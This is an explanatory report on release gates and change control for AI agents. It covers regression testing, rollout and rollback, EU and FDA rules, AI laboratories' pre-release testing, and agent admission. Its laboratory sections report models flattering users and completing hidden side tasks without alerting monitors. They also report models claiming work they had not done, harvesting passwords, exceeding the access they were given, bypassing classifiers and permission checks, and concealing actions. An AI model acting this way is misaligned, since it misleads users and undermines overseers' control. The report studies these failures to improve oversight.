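A negative flip is a case that passed under the old version and fails under the new one. The term comes from research on model updates that Chishti and colleagues cite. Suppose the refund company tests its current model and a newer one on the same 200 complaints:

| Type of complaint | Cases | Old model passes | New model passes | Newly fixed | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
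| Ordinary refund | 140 | 112 | 128 | 20 | 4 |
| Question about an order | 40 | 34 | 37 | 4 | 1 |
| Attempted fraud | 20 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| **All** | **200** | **166 (83%)** | **181 (90.5%)** | **24** | **9** |

The new model scores 7.5 percentage points higher overall, but it fails four fraud cases that the old model handled correctly. A gate that checks only the overall score would release it.

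Zhang's pipeline decides whether to release a new version of an agent by checking which cases it fixes and which it breaks. It runs the current agent on a development set, looks for common failures and produces one revised candidate. It then runs the candidate on the same cases and lists the fixes and the negative flips, which are cases the current agent passed but the candidate fails. The pipeline accepts the candidate if the fixes are worthwhile, mostly concern the failures the candidate was meant to address, and come with few negative flips. Otherwise it keeps the current version.

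Zhang reports 11 candidates on a benchmark of tool use, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model. Five of them show how the gate decided:

| Candidate | Fixes | Negative flips | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 4 | Accepted |
| 3 | 42 | 28 | Rejected |
| 7 | 9 | 15 | Rejected |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | Accepted |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | Rejected |

Candidate 3 had more fixes than any other and would have increased the number of passing cases by 14. The gate rejected it because it broke 28 cases that used to work (negative flips). The eight accepted candidates together had 142 fixes and 25 negative flips. Each release added few flips, but they could accumulate if a company compares each version only with the previous one. It should also compare each candidate with an older version it trusts.

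Zhang also ran the pipeline without this gate on a benchmark of web tasks. The final test score rose slightly, from 34.2% to 35.0%, but the number of negative flips rose from 18 to 95. Four releases exceeded Zhang's limit for regressions. None did with the gate, which is partly by design, since the gate exists to reject such releases. All of these flips come from the development cases, where the full pipeline passed 78.5%, far above its final test score, so the experiment doesn't show how many unseen tasks each release broke.

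Some negative flips happen by chance. Suppose an agent passes each of 200 cases 90% of the time. If the company runs the same version twice, each case has a $0.9 \times 0.1 = 9\%$ chance of passing and then failing, so the comparison will show about 18 negative flips even though nothing has changed. Zhang doesn't report how many flips an unchanged agent would produce.

The company can measure this noise by testing the current version against itself. It can also run each case five times and use the majority result, which would reduce the expected number of false flips in this example from 18 to fewer than two. A case that fails two of its five runs would still pass, so fraud cases need a stricter rule. For those, the company could investigate any failure and run many more tests before release.

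### Gradual rollout and pinned versions

Even a careful test set omits some of what customers do, so the company can start with one of its 12 agents on the new version. That agent takes about 333 actions a day. If the new version makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 actions, the agent has a 28% chance of making at least one on the first day and 95% within nine days. About three mistakes are likely over those nine days, compared with 36 if all 12 agents had changed at once. The slow start limits the damage only if somebody looks for the mistakes and can recognise them.

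Ge and colleagues describe how Anthropic updated its Research feature in production. The feature uses several agents that work together for a long time, so an update could reach them in the middle of a task. Anthropic kept the old and new versions running side by side and gradually moved traffic to the new one. The refund company should likewise let each conversation finish on the version that began it. An approval that is pending when the version changes needs a new check, because the new version may interpret the saved task differently.

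Customers can delay an upgrade by pinning a version, which means requesting one exact version instead of whatever the supplier currently offers under a general name. This gives them time to test the new version, but pinning may fix the model's weights without fixing the software that serves them, which is where Anthropic's 2025 faults arose.

Chishti and colleagues note that hosted services rarely provide version identifiers or detailed update notices. The web interface they used for their trial showed only model names, so they also had to record the time of each test. An organisation that runs a model on its own computers has more control, because it can fingerprint the weights and keep a copy.

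Pinning also preserves the old version's faults, including security flaws. If the supplier withdraws that version, a company that has skipped several upgrades must handle all the changes at once. The company should therefore test new versions as they appear, even if it doesn't adopt them all.

### What rollback can't reverse

A rollback doesn't recover wrong payments, and it can cause new errors if the new version has changed the data. Suppose the new version records partial refunds in a field that the old version doesn't read. After a rollback, the old version treats a partially refunded order as if it had no refund and pays the full amount. To prevent this, the new version can write both the old and new records until the company no longer expects to roll back. The company should also rehearse the rollback with data that the new version has produced, since a test on older data would miss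 the problem.

Outside systems may also have changed. A bank may have closed the old payment interface, or the supplier may have withdrawn the old model. Restoring only the prompt could create a combination nobody approved, such as last month's prompt with this month's tools. The company should restore the whole earlier baseline where it can, and run the startup checks again before the agents resume work.

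Sometimes it is enough to demote a version, which Qin and colleagues distinguish from removing it immediately. A demoted version can return to the sandbox or shadow stage for further study, or keep working in a lower-risk setting. The refund company might let a doubtful version answer questions about orders while the old one handles payments.

If a change can't practically be reversed, such as deleting the old order database, the approval should state this so that the approver knowingly accepts a permanent change. The tests beforehand also have to be more thorough.

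### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires AI systems it classifies as high-risk to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. According to Schnurr, a later change is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment. A customer or other third party that makes such a change takes on the provider's legal duties.

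In Schnurr's main example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's personnel department starts using it for internal promotions, feeds it performance reviews and adds analysis of applicants' videos. These changes are likely to be substantial if the original assessment did not anticipate them.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one that significantly changes the system's accuracy. The department might lower the cutoff for its shortlist through a settings page, without changing the code or the training data. Schnurr considers both cases uncertain and asks for official guidance with examples. The Act exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them in the original assessment.

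A new assessment needn't repeat every test. Schnurr cites the European Commission's general guide to product rules, under which tests of unaffected aspects remain valid. The list of retest triggers serves the same purpose inside a company.

The amended Act has been in force since 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), but its high-risk requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight, don't apply yet. Schnurr said in June 2026 that the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification, and it appears not to have published a draft by early December. Until it publishes the guidelines, a provider that replaces a model has to judge for itself whether the change is substantial.

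### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers obtain approval for future changes along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan in which the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one.

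A company whose software looks for fractures in X-rays might write a plan for retraining it on images from new scanners. The plan would specify which images the company may use, which tests the retrained software must pass and what could go wrong for patients. Such a plan would not cover using the software to look for tumours.

The FDA's final guidance, dated 18 August 2025, covers the agency's three main routes to market for devices. It also explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that FDA guidance doesn't create legally enforceable duties.

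The FDA and EU approaches both depend on whether the original approval covered the change, but they differ in how much the manufacturer must settle beforehand. An FDA plan ties each permitted change to a method of testing it, and the regulator reviews both before the change happens. The EU definition depends on whether the provider foresaw the change in the original assessment, so providers can choose how broadly to write that assessment. Schnurr notes that this choice affects who must carry out assessments later. A very broad description could spare a provider many new assessments, but it would be harder to support with tests.

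The refund company could use a plan like the FDA's for its own routine changes. It might approve in advance any prompt edit that only adds product names, provided the critical tests pass and nobody changes the checks at the same time. A higher refund limit would still need separate approval. The plan couldn't cover an unannounced change by the model's supplier, because the company can't describe or test the change before it takes effect.

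## Gates at AI laboratories before a model is used or released

An AI supplier puts a new model through its own gates before the refund company can test it. Staff at the laboratory usually decide first whether colleagues may use the model, and later whether customers may. Two companies have described these decisions in unusual detail, each after a gate failed to catch a problem. OpenAI released a ChatGPT update in 2025 and withdrew it within days. Anthropic opened a model to its own employees in 2026 after a review that missed the behaviour the company later found most worrying. Both cases come from live use, and both accounts are the companies' own.

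### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, after putting it through four kinds of test. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

| Kind of test | What it examined | What it showed |
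|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared datasets | Generally good results |
| Expert testing | How the model came across to experienced staff who spent time with it | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
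| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who received the new version | These users seemed to like it |

OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as blocking. It was also extending its tests for invented facts and deception, but used those more to track progress than to stop a launch. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

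Only the expert testers gave a warning, and it was vague. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no tester identified it as the problem with this version, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI now says it was wrong to launch the update on the strength of its good scores despite a few people's unease.

By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

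### How separate improvements can combine badly

The update combined several changes, including better use of customers' feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI initially thought that the changes together may have made the model more sycophantic.

The sycophancy arose during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. One of the changes added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

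Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user plans to spend their savings on a hopeless invention, and the primary signal scores a candid answer six points above a flattering one. One change narrows the gap by four points and another narrows it by three. The candid answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer scores one point higher and training starts to reinforce flattery.

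Testing the combined version is necessary, but OpenAI did that and still missed the fault because none of the tests measured it. The A/B test was especially unlikely to find it because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for people.

### Behaviour as grounds for blocking

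OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

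There is less evidence of how OpenAI has applied the promise. Its system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reports scores for sycophancy, so the company now measures it around a release, but the scores don't show that worse ones would have stopped the launch. OpenAI appears not to have described any case since then in which testers' unease held back a model that had passed its other tests. It also appears not to have said how many testers it takes to hold back a model, or who may overrule them.

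Those details matter because a feeling that something is off will often be a false alarm. If any uneasy tester could stop a launch indefinitely, few versions would go out, and managers would learn to discount the objections. A laboratory would do better to treat such a warning as an inconclusive result. The testers would have a few days to say what bothers them and build a test for it, and the launch would wait until the test was done. In April 2025, testers might have given both versions a few hundred bad plans and counted how often each one praised them.

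### The 24-hour window for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's case concerns an earlier gate, between training a model and letting employees use it. The company used to allow internal use as soon as tests during training suggested that a version was ready. Employees could then run it as a coding agent on the company's systems, sometimes in auto mode, with few requests for approval.

Claude Mythos Preview looked so capable during training that Anthropic added a restriction on its early use. The company kept the first usable version out of agentic tools for 24 hours and gave access only to a small testing group, according to the model's *System Card* (April 2026). Anthropic wanted to reduce the risk that a misaligned model, one pursuing goals its developers don't want, would act against it from inside the company's systems.

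Staff from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen lightweight assessments in parallel. In one, another AI model probed Mythos Preview in simulated scenarios. The team repeated this on a variant whose internal activity they had altered to suppress any suspicion that it was being tested. Other assessments measured:

- whether the model could evade safeguards
- whether it deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities
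- how much it could reason without writing its reasoning down

The team also replayed a week of real prompts from employees' coding sessions and reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make it up) or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The model refused to help with either theft, even under pressure, and once told the user about a malicious system prompt instead of obeying it. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had not done or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. The team recommended going ahead. Research leadership reviewed the recommendation before Anthropic lifted the block, and internal use began on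 24 February 2026.

### What the window missed

Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation, it shut down every similar evaluation that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another posted internal code on a public web page against the user's wishes. Early versions also searched the memory of running programs for passwords and keys, and in several cases gained access that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In rare cases the model tried to conceal what it had done.

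None of the most concerning behaviours had shown up during the 24 hours. Anthropic gives three reasons:

- **Long, rare events:** The worst behaviour came up in long working sessions, which the automated auditor finds hard to simulate convincingly, and much of it was so rare that finding it takes a great many transcripts.
- **Few users:** Keeping access to a small group limited the variety of situations that the model met.
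- **Little time:** A one-day deadline encouraged the team to look for the most blatant failures.

An audit before release can miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's completions. If a behaviour occurred in one session out of 10,000, the 2,300 sessions of the system card's standard automated audit would have about a 21% chance of containing even one case, assuming they resembled everyday work. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 sessions. The audit uses scenarios designed to provoke trouble, which improves the odds, but only for the kinds of trouble its designers thought of.

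Anthropic still considers the 24-hour window worthwhile and said in April that it would repeat it for future models. It planned to rehearse the tests on an earlier version, so that technical problems wouldn't use up the 24 hours, and to run more of the tests inside the software that employees use. By then it had given its auditor real tools on isolated computers, sometimes with copies of the company's code.

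### Later models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, reports that the model did not advance the capability frontier. The next model that did was Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June to selected partners, with a more restricted version, Fable 5, for everyone else. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for these two models nor its *System Card* (2026) for their September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, has a section on a testing window before internal use. Anthropic may have repeated the window without giving it a section, but outsiders can't tell whether it made the planned improvements.

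Both later cards rely on monitored internal use. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview had. Monitoring also caught at least one "turf war", in which agents sharing computing resources used aggressive tactics against one another to finish their mathematics problems. Mythos 5 suspected that it was being tested more often than its predecessors did. Anthropic thought this probably hadn't undermined its conclusions, partly because the model seemed to have difficulty distinguishing ordinary work from audits that used real code.

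In September, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog commentary on the company's own risk assessment, notes that monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. There was no monitoring record for one incident in which permission checks had been bypassed.

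Internal access can also include many people outside the company. Anthropic pays many people through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 until April 2026, about 50,000 of them had access without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging. A gate before internal use therefore needs a list of who counts as internal.

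After isolation failures in its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic set requirements that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

### A warning overruled and a warning that never came

OpenAI received a warning before launch and overruled it. The remedy is to change who can stop a release and on what evidence, as the company promised to do. More testing of the same kind would have produced more good scores, which would have made the testers easier to overrule.

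Anthropic's problem was different, because its tests couldn't reveal the behaviour that mattered. That behaviour would appear only after the model had worked for longer and in more varied conditions. A stronger veto would have changed little, because the team's evidence favoured going ahead. Extending the testing window to a week would also leave most of the problem unsolved, because a gate before internal use exists to prevent the long, varied and unrestricted work that would expose the behaviour.

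A laboratory could limit what the model can do instead of how many people may use it. Hundreds of employees could try a new version on real tasks while software prevents it from reading stored passwords, publishing anything outside the company or stopping other people's jobs. Under these limits, the version that shut down everyone's evaluations could have ended only the one its user named. Staff would widen the permissions in stages as monitored sessions accumulate. Anthropic added controls of this kind, classifiers and a filter on outgoing traffic, after its models had used public web pages to share confidential material.

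The two cases have some things in common. OpenAI also lacked a test, since nothing in its process measured sycophancy, and Anthropic also had hints. While monitoring training, Anthropic had seen the model exploit loopholes to earn rewards. This caused some concern, but nobody knew whether the model would do the same in real work. During the window itself, Anthropic also found invented steps and greater skill at hidden tasks. A reviewer who gave those hints more weight might have asked for tighter permissions in February.

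### What the laboratories' safety frameworks require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for the most serious risks from their models, such as help with biological weapons. The entries below describe OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, and the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026. Anthropic's entry also covers practices reported alongside the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have revised their frameworks since those dates.

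| Company | Before internal use | Before release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability; the framework also covers major agents that only employees use | Sufficient safeguards if a model reaches the "High" level | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |
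| Anthropic | In practice, the new testing window, first used for Mythos Preview | An assessment against risk thresholds, with a published discussion if the model is significantly more capable than those in the last Risk Report | The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination on risk; research leadership reviewed the Mythos Preview window |
| Google DeepMind | A safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that risks are acceptable, for large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research | A safety case for each critical capability level that the model has reached | A corporate governance body |

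These frameworks would probably not have stopped either failure. A flattering chatbot is far from the catastrophes they address, and OpenAI acknowledges that its review of general behaviour was less formal than its review of those risks. The frameworks also don't explain every decision to hold a model back. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because the model is skilled at attacking software, though the company says its policy did not require the restriction.

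A gate on internal use matters most for a model that is never released, because a release gate would never apply to it. The blogger thezvi discusses one such model in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic calls it Model 2, and it is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and will remain for internal use only.

thezvi also doubts that laboratories will keep to thresholds as written. When a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, thezvi expects the company to change the wording. Something close to this had already happened. In April, Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met its threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons. It applied the meaning it had intended and said it would probably revise the text. The wording for biological weapons in the August report is narrower and asks whether a model can substitute for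 scarce human expertise.

Anthropic has a reasonable case that the old wording applied to models it was never meant to cover. thezvi agrees that if rules could never be relaxed, they would have to be lax from the start, but wants a much stronger justification for changing a rule in response to a pending event. The refund company faces the same temptation to change a rule when it corrects a check to release a payment, except that at Anthropic the people who write the threshold also want to use the model.

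METR and the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 before its release. Anthropic says that outside evaluators' input contributes to its launch decisions, but none of them holds a veto under the arrangements it describes. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, may request an external review of the risk report, though thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August edition.

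### What a gate should measure

Thresholds are also becoming harder to test. Anthropic used to give each model a set of research tasks, and failure showed that the model was below the level of concern. Mythos 5 exceeded the human-based thresholds on all but one of these tasks, so Anthropic no longer relies on them for its conclusion. It relies more on whether employees think the model could replace them, and on trends over time. The measurements can also be wrong. One task measures how much a model speeds up the training of a smaller one, and Anthropic discovered that the results had varied with the processor each run was assigned. When every run used the same hardware, the measured speedup for Mythos Preview rose from 42 times to 61 times. Both are far above the threshold of four, so the error didn't affect the decision, but it would have mattered for a model near the threshold.

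One alternative to a fixed set of tasks is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the word that actually came next at each of $N$ places in a text, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A model has a perplexity of 4 if it always gives the right word a probability of one quarter, and 2 if it always gives it one half. Lower perplexity is better. It takes little compute to measure, and models can't saturate it as they have saturated the research tasks.

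However, perplexity does not measure much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its agents grew more powerful, and the limit would give it a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning.

There is still a good argument for gates that take capability into account, because a gate that tested only conduct would have treated Mythos Preview as the safest model so far. It scored better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of good conduct, yet Anthropic judged that it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model the company had released, because it could do more damage in the rare cases when it misbehaved.

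The choice of measure can decide which model is stopped. Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, gives Mythos Preview about 159 points and Mythos 5 about 161. On a test of how well models can stand in for the company's researchers, Mythos Preview scores higher, at 54.8% against 50.3%, according to figures thezvi quotes. Of these two models, a limit of 160 on the index would stop only Mythos 5, and a limit of 52% on the research test would stop only Mythos Preview. Model 2 is 1.5 points ahead on the index, about a month of ordinary progress by thezvi's estimate, but it scores 62.8% on the research test. The index is also imprecise. The 95% intervals for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 both include 160, so both results would be inconclusive under a gate that accounted for this uncertainty.

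## Admitting a new agent

Once a laboratory has released a model, each company that builds an agent on it must decide whether to let that agent into its systems. The refund company wants a thirteenth agent to handle complaints in Spanish. Agent 13 will read the same orders as the other 12 and pay from the same account, so it needs credentials, such as a key to the order database. Before issuing them, the company must establish what the agent is, what it may do, and how it behaves both alone and with the others.

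### The registry entry

An agent registry holds a record of every approved agent. The Cloud Security Alliance, in *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), a specification, requires five facts before an agent can access anything: a unique identifier, credentials tied to it, an owner, a purpose and a list of claimed abilities. The registry that Kaptein and colleagues describe also records a risk class and a hash of the agent's definition. Agent 13's entry might look like this:

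| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of customer service | Somebody answers for the agent and can be reached during a halt |
| Purpose | Refund complaints in Spanish | Reviewers can see which tools are unnecessary |
| Risk class | Medium, because it pays out money | Sets the amount of testing |
| Tools | Order lookup, messages, refunds | Lists the gates to test |
| Model version | The supplier's exact version name | Shows which test results apply |
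| Authority | Refunds up to $100 without approval, only to the customer's card; may not create agents | Gives the policy engine its limits |
| Definition hash | 64 characters | Reveals later edits |

Purpose is the hardest field for software to use, because someone has to judge whether a tool serves it. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* compares the company's own toolkit with the Cloud Security Alliance's framework, and rates the toolkit as fully meeting the ownership requirement but only partially meeting the purpose requirement.

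### Why an edited prompt needs a new registration

Software writes the agent's prompt, tool list, permissions, policy version and model name to one file in a fixed order, then hashes the file with a standard function such as SHA-256. The registry stores the hash where the agent can't change it, and the startup check compares that hash with the running definition.

In the scheme Kaptein and colleagues describe, revising a prompt or adding a tool requires a new registration with a new hash, and the old version is retired. This applies even to a one-word edit, because the test results in the registry are for the old text and one word can reverse a rule.

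A tolerance for small edits would miss such a word. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes a detector that measures the similarity of two prompts by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number that appear in either. Adding one new word to a prompt with 100 distinct words gives a similarity of 100/101, or 0.99, and the detector rates anything from 0.80 up as low risk. If the added word is "not" and the prompt already contains "not" elsewhere, the similarity is exactly 1. The detector can help people find large rewrites, but they can't use it to decide which edits are safe to exempt. The company can still keep the retest short when the edit is small.

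### What a matching hash can't show

The hash still matches if the supplier changes a hosted model without renaming it, so the company also needs the daily behaviour tests from its change control. The hash also doesn't cover the orders and handbooks the agent reads while it works, or a script it writes for itself after startup, and it doesn't show whether the prompt is well written.

The stored hash is also only as trustworthy as its storage. Madatha's software stamps its list of installed definitions with a key kept on the developer's machine. Any program running under the same user account can read that key and forge a valid stamp, so by default the stamp detects accidental changes but not deliberate ones by an attacker with that access. The published check for Madatha's audit log compares each line only with that line's own hash, so it doesn't detect a deleted line.

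### Tests on 237 agent definitions

Madatha's control plane is software that governs the definitions of coding agents before they reach a developer's tools. It recomputes the hash of each downloaded definition and aborts the installation if the hash is wrong. It also assigns each agent to one of five permission tiers, from read-only to unrestricted, and blocks the installation of any definition that lists a tool outside its tier.

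Madatha tested the software on 237 definitions from its own registry, all of which converted cleanly into the formats of seven coding tools. Madatha then planted 45 violations, and the software caught them all: 10 files altered after registration, 15 definitions with excessive tools, and 20 dangerous commands or file paths. Madatha stresses that the hand-written detectors were matching inputs built for them to detect, so the result shows that the checks work as specified. The result does not measure how often the checks would miss violations in real use.

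A separate survey of 10,008 public code repositories examined how people manage such files without the control plane. Among 6,145 configuration files for AI agents, 58% had never been revised after their first version, partly because half were no more than about four months old. Only 31 declared any limits on permissions, although the program used to find these declarations was unreliable.

Madatha's main finding is that 10.1% of the configuration files were exact copies of files in other, independent repositories. But about four-fifths of the files behind that percentage were ordinary automation scripts, so it doesn't show how often people copy agent definitions. The finding on permissions matters more for admission, because a company that takes a definition from a public repository will probably have to write the permission limits itself.

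Madatha notes that several coding tools, including Codex and Windsurf, do little or nothing to block an agent from using a tool outside its declared permissions. An installation check can confirm that an agent's definition contains the right limits, but a gate still has to enforce them on each call.

### The admission sequence

The checks should run from cheap to expensive, so that an agent without an owner never takes up a week of testing.

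| Stage | What the company checks | Failure that rejects agent 13 | Failure that restricts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | It has an owner and its own key | Nobody accepts ownership | None |
| Configuration | The running definition matches the registry | The hashes differ | An optional tool doesn't work, so the agent starts without it |
| Permitted authority | Its permissions fit its purpose, and every gate works | It depends on authority that nobody involved may grant | It has an unnecessary tool, which the company removes |
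| Behaviour in isolation | It handles test complaints in a sandbox | It breaks a hard rule too often | It handles one type of complaint badly, so others take those |
| Behaviour with the existing agents | All 13 work on shared test orders | It causes losses that no available limit would prevent | It overloads a shared service, so the company caps its volume |
| Limited operation | It serves a few real customers, with refunds up to $25 | It causes a serious incident | It makes too many small errors, so it stays at this stage |
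| Full operation | The usual startup and runtime checks continue | It no longer matches its registration | A new weakness appears, so it returns to limited operation |

The company should reject an agent that fails a check if it can't tell who is responsible for the agent or what the agent is running, or if no enforceable limit would contain the harm. If the fault lies in one ability that the company can remove, restricting the agent is enough. Kaptein and colleagues reject an agent before its first task if its documentation is missing or its hash has changed. They also reject an agent scheduled outside its permitted hours, though delaying it would be enough. A rejected agent can be resubmitted after correction, but the corrected definition has a new hash and starts from the first stage.

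Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reports similar advice from OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security. If a company's controls are too weak for an agent, the company should build better ones or cut the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are enough.

The Cloud Security Alliance divides limited operation into levels named after human jobs. An agent spends at least two weeks as an "intern", when it only reads and reports. It then spends at least four weeks as a "junior", proposing actions for people to approve, and needs an acceptance rate above 95% to advance. A "senior" acts within limits and notifies people afterwards. Refund processing is an example at this level, so agent 13 would need at least six weeks to reach that level. Promotion also requires a security review, evidence of business value, a clean incident record and formal approval.

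The acceptance rate is a poor test of an agent's quality, because an agent could pass when its reviewers approve out of habit. The forged requests the company uses to test its reviewers would show whether they check what they approve.

A fixed period also provides more evidence about an agent that acts often than about one that acts rarely. To advance beyond "senior", an agent needs eight weeks without a critical incident. At 333 actions a day, that is 18,648 actions, which would support a claim of fewer than one critical incident in about 6,200 actions. An agent that acts ten times a week would complete only 80 actions, and a record of 80 without a critical incident is compatible with an incident rate of up to 3.7%. The company should set a minimum number of actions as well as a minimum time. The framework includes one case, an unnamed healthcare IT team that took an agent through the first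 two levels, but doesn't compare it with a team that took a different approach.

### Agents that create other agents

An agent may be able to create helpers, and each helper is a new agent that needs credentials. The basic rule is that an agent may not pass on more authority than it holds. If $C_0$ is the first agent's set of permissions, $C_1$ its helper's and $C_2$ the set of a helper created by that helper, then

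$$C_0 \supseteq C_1 \supseteq C_2.$$

*Multi-Agent Delegation Chains*, a tutorial for Microsoft's toolkit, describes a manager agent that may read data, write data, search and deploy software. The manager creates a researcher that may read and search. The researcher then creates a data reader that may only read, and only for 24 hours. If the researcher tries to create an agent that can deploy software, the toolkit blocks the attempt because the researcher doesn't have that permission, even though the manager does. When an operator revokes the researcher's identity, the data reader also loses its access.

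Suppose agent 4 at the refund company has permission to create helpers and creates one to search old complaints for a photograph that a customer may have reused. The helper gets permission only to read past complaints, and only for an hour. The company can approve a standard definition for such helpers in advance so that each one can skip the full admission sequence. If agent 4 writes a new prompt for its helper, the helper no longer matches the standard definition, and its new definition needs its own registration.

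The rule limits the kinds of permission but not the total amount. If agent 4 may pay out $2,000 a day and gives each of three helpers the same allowance, no helper exceeds its parent's limit, but the four together can pay out $8,000 a day. Any allowance for a helper should therefore be deducted from agent 4's own.

A helper that can't pay refunds itself can also send a message asking agent 7, which has permission, to pay one. The gate would allow the payment because it would check only agent 7's permission. To prevent this, the request has to carry the identity of the agent that started it, and the policy engine has to check the permissions of both agents.

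Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank whose advisory and trading agents must not share certain information. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal and delegates a task to the trading agent. The trading agent's answer may give the advisory agent related trading information, so it can cross the barrier even though each agent stayed within its permissions. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that the delegating agent's record should at least take on the highest data sensitivity and any barrier markers from the delegated task. They leave open how much the other agent's violations should count toward the delegating agent's violation score.

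### Why a new agent can change the group

An agent that behaves well alone may not behave well in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

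With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 but only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, the gap was three points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points with the other four models. A company therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of the single agent, or from the same team's results on another task. Each combination of model and team design ran about 30 times.

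Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves a problem to somebody else. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only four points higher after adjusting statistically for these three behaviours. The adjustment relies on labels from a language model that was given each run's result, so the exact share of the gap that these behaviours explain is uncertain. Peer review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to write a safety specification and give one agent authority over the whole program's safety.

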